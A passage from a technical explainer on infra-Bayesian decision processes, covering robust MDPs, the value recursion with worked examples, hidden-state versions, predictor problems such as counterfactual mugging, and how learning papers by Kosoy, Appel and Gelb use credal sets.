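An infra-MDP is another name for a robust MDP with rectangular transitions. If every K(s, a) contains only one distribution, it is an ordinary MDP.

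### The value of a policy

A policy π specifies an action for every history. Once we fix π, K gives a credal set for the next state after each history, and repeated semidirect products join these into one credal set of infinite histories. Let h_π be its functional. The value of π is the worst-case expectation of the discounted reward,

h_π(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

and the agent chooses a policy with the highest value.

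Gelb (2025) builds the same set from copolicies in *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, the fourth part of her *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. A copolicy picks one distribution from K(s, a) after every history and action. A copolicy and π together determine a distribution over histories, and the closed convex hull of these distributions is the credal set. K depends only on the current state and action, but a copolicy may depend on the whole history. In the two-state system, for example, the chance of leaving state 0 could be 0.2 on the first visit and 0.4 on the second.

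Credal sets can also come from ignoring detail. Suppose a large MDP has two states in which a machine is off and two in which it is on. The machine turns on with probability 0.2 from one off state and 0.4 from the other, and it stays on with probability 0.5 from one on state and 0.6 from the other. Merging the two off states and the two on states gives the two-state system. If merged states have the same rewards, a policy's value in the two-state system is a lower bound on its value in the large MDP.

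### Why planning is recursive

Crispness lets us take the present reward and the discount outside the expectation, since h(c + γf) = c + γh(f). Here c is the present reward and f is the discounted reward from the next state onwards. Doing this at every step gives the recursion for robust MDPs,

V(s) = the maximum over a of r(s, a) + γ·K(s, a)(V),

where K(s, a)(V) is the smallest expected value of V at the next state.

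In the two-state system, let state 1 give a reward of 1, state 0 give nothing, and γ be 0.5. There is only one action, so there is no maximum to take. State 1 has the higher value, so the worst case is always the lowest chance of being there next, which is 0.2 from state 0 and 0.5 from state 1:

V(0) = 0.5 × (0.2·V(1) + 0.8·V(0)),

V(1) = 1 + 0.5 × (0.5·V(1) + 0.5·V(0)).

The first equation gives V(0) = V(1)/6. Substituting this into the second gives V(1) = 24/17 ≈ 1.412, so V(0) = 4/17 ≈ 0.235.

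An agent can also find these values by starting from zero and applying the recursion repeatedly. The first three rounds give (0, 1), (0.1, 1.25) and (0.165, 1.3375) for (V(0), V(1)). Each round at least halves the largest error, because K(s, a) has Lipschitz constant 1 and γ = 0.5.

Appel and Kosoy proved that every infra-MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The idea is that switching to the policy that is best from the current state never makes the worst case worse.

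Without crispness, the agent can still work backwards through the histories, but a state no longer has a single value. The first two rows of the table use the C-additive entropic functional −ln E[exp(−f)] for a fair coin. The last two use the updated belief for g = 0 from the three-outcome game. This belief is homogeneous and has corners (0.2, 0.8; 0) and (1.2, 0.4; 0).

| Situation | First option | Second option | Better option |
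|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is now | A sure 0.4: 0.4 | 1 on heads: 0.380 | First |
| The choice is one step away, γ = 0.5 | A sure 0.4: 0.2 | 1 on heads: 0.219 | Second |
| No reward so far | 1 on a: 0.2 | 0.4 on b: 0.16 | First |
| Reward of 1 so far | 1 on a: 1.2 | 0.4 on b: 1.32 | Second |

With the entropic functional, the best choice depends on the date, while with the homogeneous belief it depends on how much the agent has already received.

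### The same recursion with losses

Gelb works with losses and largest expected values, and she calls the process a supra-MDP. In her example, conservationists manage a population of Sumatran tigers. If they patrol against poachers, the population dies out in a given year with probability 0.06. If they do nothing, the probability lies between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well connected the subpopulations are.

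Suppose that each year without tigers costs 1, each year of management costs 0.2, and γ = 0.9. Extinction then costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Always managing has an expected loss of 4.81. Never managing has an expected loss of 4.19 if the yearly risk is 0.08 and 6.43 if it is 0.2, so managing is better under the worst-case rule.

For a fixed number of years, Gelb computes the policy backwards from the last year. Her printed recursion omits the current year's loss, which can change the answer. In the last year there is no reason to manage, so the loss is 0 if the population is alive and 1 if it is extinct. In the year before, without discounting, the printed formula gives 0.06 for managing and 0.2 for doing nothing, so managing looks better. Including the loss from managing raises its total to 0.26, so doing nothing is better. With three years left, managing is better again, with a loss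 of 0.508 against 0.56.

### Hidden states

In an infra-POMDP, the partially observed version, the agent sees only an observation B(s), a function of the state s. A credal set describes the initial state, and a policy can depend only on past actions and observations. The definition also covers noisy sensors, because the state can include the sensor's reading.

Hidden states enlarge the class of hypotheses. A random walk with a fixed but unknown chance of moving up, somewhere in [0.4, 0.6], is not an infra-MDP on the walk's positions, because its steps are not independent choices from the interval. It is an infra-POMDP if the hidden state includes that chance. A crisp causal law assigns to each policy the credal set of histories that a fixed set of environments can produce. Gelb proves that every such law can be written as an infra-POMDP by making the environment part of the hidden state.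 The agent is initially completely ignorant about which environment it is in, and all later transitions have ordinary probabilities.

The simple recursion no longer finds the best policy, because the agent must act the same way in all hidden states that look alike. In the three-outcome game, the hidden state is a, b or c, and the agent sees only "c" or "not c". A recursion over hidden states would bet on a in state a and on b in state b, but the agent cannot do this because it cannot tell a from b.

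One remedy is to compare complete plans in advance, but with two actions and two possible observations, there are more than two billion (2³¹) plans for five steps. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent usually keeps a belief about the hidden state instead and updates it after each observation. In the three-outcome game, that belief stops being crisp after one observation.

### What the learning papers use

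A learner has several hypotheses and does not know which is true. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies this problem without states. Each arm (action) has a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes, and in every round an adversary may choose any distribution from it. The regret is the highest reward the learner could guarantee if it knew the credal sets, minus the reward it receives.

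One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights. Residents make a fixed expected number of trips, but nobody can predict how they divide them between the beach and the cinema. In normalised units, the example has one trip in total, and the road that crosses both routes carries half a trip. Under her formula, equal light durations give a reward of −0.5 however the residents divide their trips. Doubling the green light for the beach road and the red light for the cinema road gives a reward from −1.083 to −0.583, depending on where they go.

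In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) generalise this to any rule that assigns a credal set of observations to each action. The "action" may be a policy for a whole episode, so their framework includes infra-MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps. For these infra-MDPs, they show that very simple hypotheses are enough. For each state and time, such a hypothesis recommends one action, gives a lower bound on one expected value after it, and places no constraint on what follows any other action. In the two-state system with γ = 0.5, the corresponding lower bounds on the expected V of the next state are 8/17 from state 0 and 14/17 from state 1. These two bounds alone guarantee the values 4/17 and 24/17.

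The estimator works like a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor and the market assigns probabilities to the next observation. Suppose a hypothesis says that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the market's probability of heads is 0.8. The bettor bets according to the nearest distribution in its set, 0.6. Heads then multiplies its wealth by 0.890, and tails multiplies it by 1.439. The expected factor is 1 under the market's probability and 1.11 if the true chance of heads is 0.6. If the market's probability lies inside the interval, the bettor does not bet.

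A vague hypothesis is therefore not penalized for what it leaves unpredicted. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that a Bayesian learner, by contrast, may fail to learn the rule for the even bits if none of its hypotheses describes the odd bits correctly. Suppose each round of the market reveals one odd and one even bit, and the odds give the even bit an equal chance of being 0 or 1. The bettor for "every even bit is 0" then multiplies its wealth by 1.707 when the even bit is 0, whatever the odd bit is.

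The market also needs a pessimistic bettor. Suppose that under the true hypothesis an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, the arm always gives 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor never bets against it, but the agent overestimates the arm. The pessimistic bettor profits from such overestimates.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) removes probabilities. A hypothesis assigns a set of possible labels to each situation, which makes it a kernel with sharp values. For instance, in a Python file that begins with "2=", the next character must be "=", but many characters can follow "2==". The learner also predicts a set, and it makes a mistake if that set omits the actual label or includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy leaves out the more general case, sets of distributions, for simplicity.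 She adds that when a process changes over time, it is not always clear what the probabilities would mean.

### Predictors and missing probability

Gelb goes beyond crisp infradistributions in the last part of her sequence, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which covers problems where a predictor knows the agent's policy. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

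In Gelb's model, the hidden state includes the predicted policy, and the agent is completely ignorant of it. If the agent acts against the prediction, the transition returns the zero measure, which removes that branch's probability. Her scaled losses are 0 for gaining $10,000, 0.990 for gaining nothing and 1 for losing $100.

| Agent's policy | Loss if predicted to pay | Loss if predicted to refuse | Worst case | Worst case if no probability disappears |
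|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

If the agent pays and the prediction was "refuse", half the probability is missing, and the a-measure has scale 0.5 and offset 0.5. The agent's beliefs are cohomogeneous when expressed in terms of rewards. With the missing probability, the agent pays, which is worth $4,950 on average, whereas a crisp version that keeps the impossible branches would make it refuse.

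| Work | What a hypothesis uses | Type | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy on bandits | Credal sets of outcomes | Crisp | Smallest expected reward |
| Appel and Kosoy | Credal sets of observations | Crisp | Smallest expected reward |
| Kosoy on ambiguous labels | Sets of labels | Sharp | Number of mistakes |
| Gelb on supra-MDPs | Credal sets of next states | Crisp | Largest expected loss |
| Gelb on predictors | Sets of measures with mass at most 1 | Cohomogeneous, for rewards | Largest expected loss |
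| Aryal and colleagues | A-measures with scales and offsets | General | Smallest expected reward |

### Are general infradistributions necessary?

Most of this work uses only crisp beliefs, which don't need arbitrary scales and offsets. Kosoy and Appel's original reason for allowing them was that a dynamically consistent agent's beliefs usually stop being crisp when it updates.

That answer is correct for the agent it describes, but the learning algorithms with proven guarantees work differently. Appel and Kosoy's estimator changes the bettors' wealth but leaves every hypothesis, and so every credal set, unchanged. Kosoy's bandit algorithm, a variant of the upper confidence bound method, acts on the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the data. Neither uses scales or offsets, and neither has to be dynamically consistent in the sense of the three-outcome game. The regret bound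 applies to the algorithm's behaviour over the whole run, so it holds even if a fresh worst-case calculation would select a different next action.

An agent in an infra-MDP also has no reason to update within a hypothesis, because it sees the state and K(s, a) is already its belief about what follows. Updating becomes useful when the state is hidden and the agent needs a summary of its observations that is shorter than a list of plans. None of the algorithms above provides such a summary. Appel and Kosoy's framework can in principle include hidden states within an episode by treating a complete plan as a single action, but the number of plans is then enormous again. They do not claim that their algorithm is computationally efficient even when the state is fully observed.

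The program of Aryal and colleagues updates explicitly, but it is weak evidence that learning requires scales and offsets. Although their problems have no states that change over time, their agent's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, whereas Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds for bandits and infra-MDPs grow roughly as the square root of that number. The settings differ, so this comparison does not show that updating causes the higher regret.

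Kosoy has since said that she is not sure the update rule was necessary, and that good learning algorithms seem to matter more in practice. She also considers it an open question which class of infradistributions is right. Her regret bounds for bandits suggested a class even narrower than the crisp one, in which linear equations define each credal set, as in the traffic example. Cohomogeneous infradistributions seem to work better in infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and they make conjunction continuous in infra-Bayesian logic. Problems with predictors also need the cohomogeneous class, and in them the missing probability is present before the agent has observed anything.
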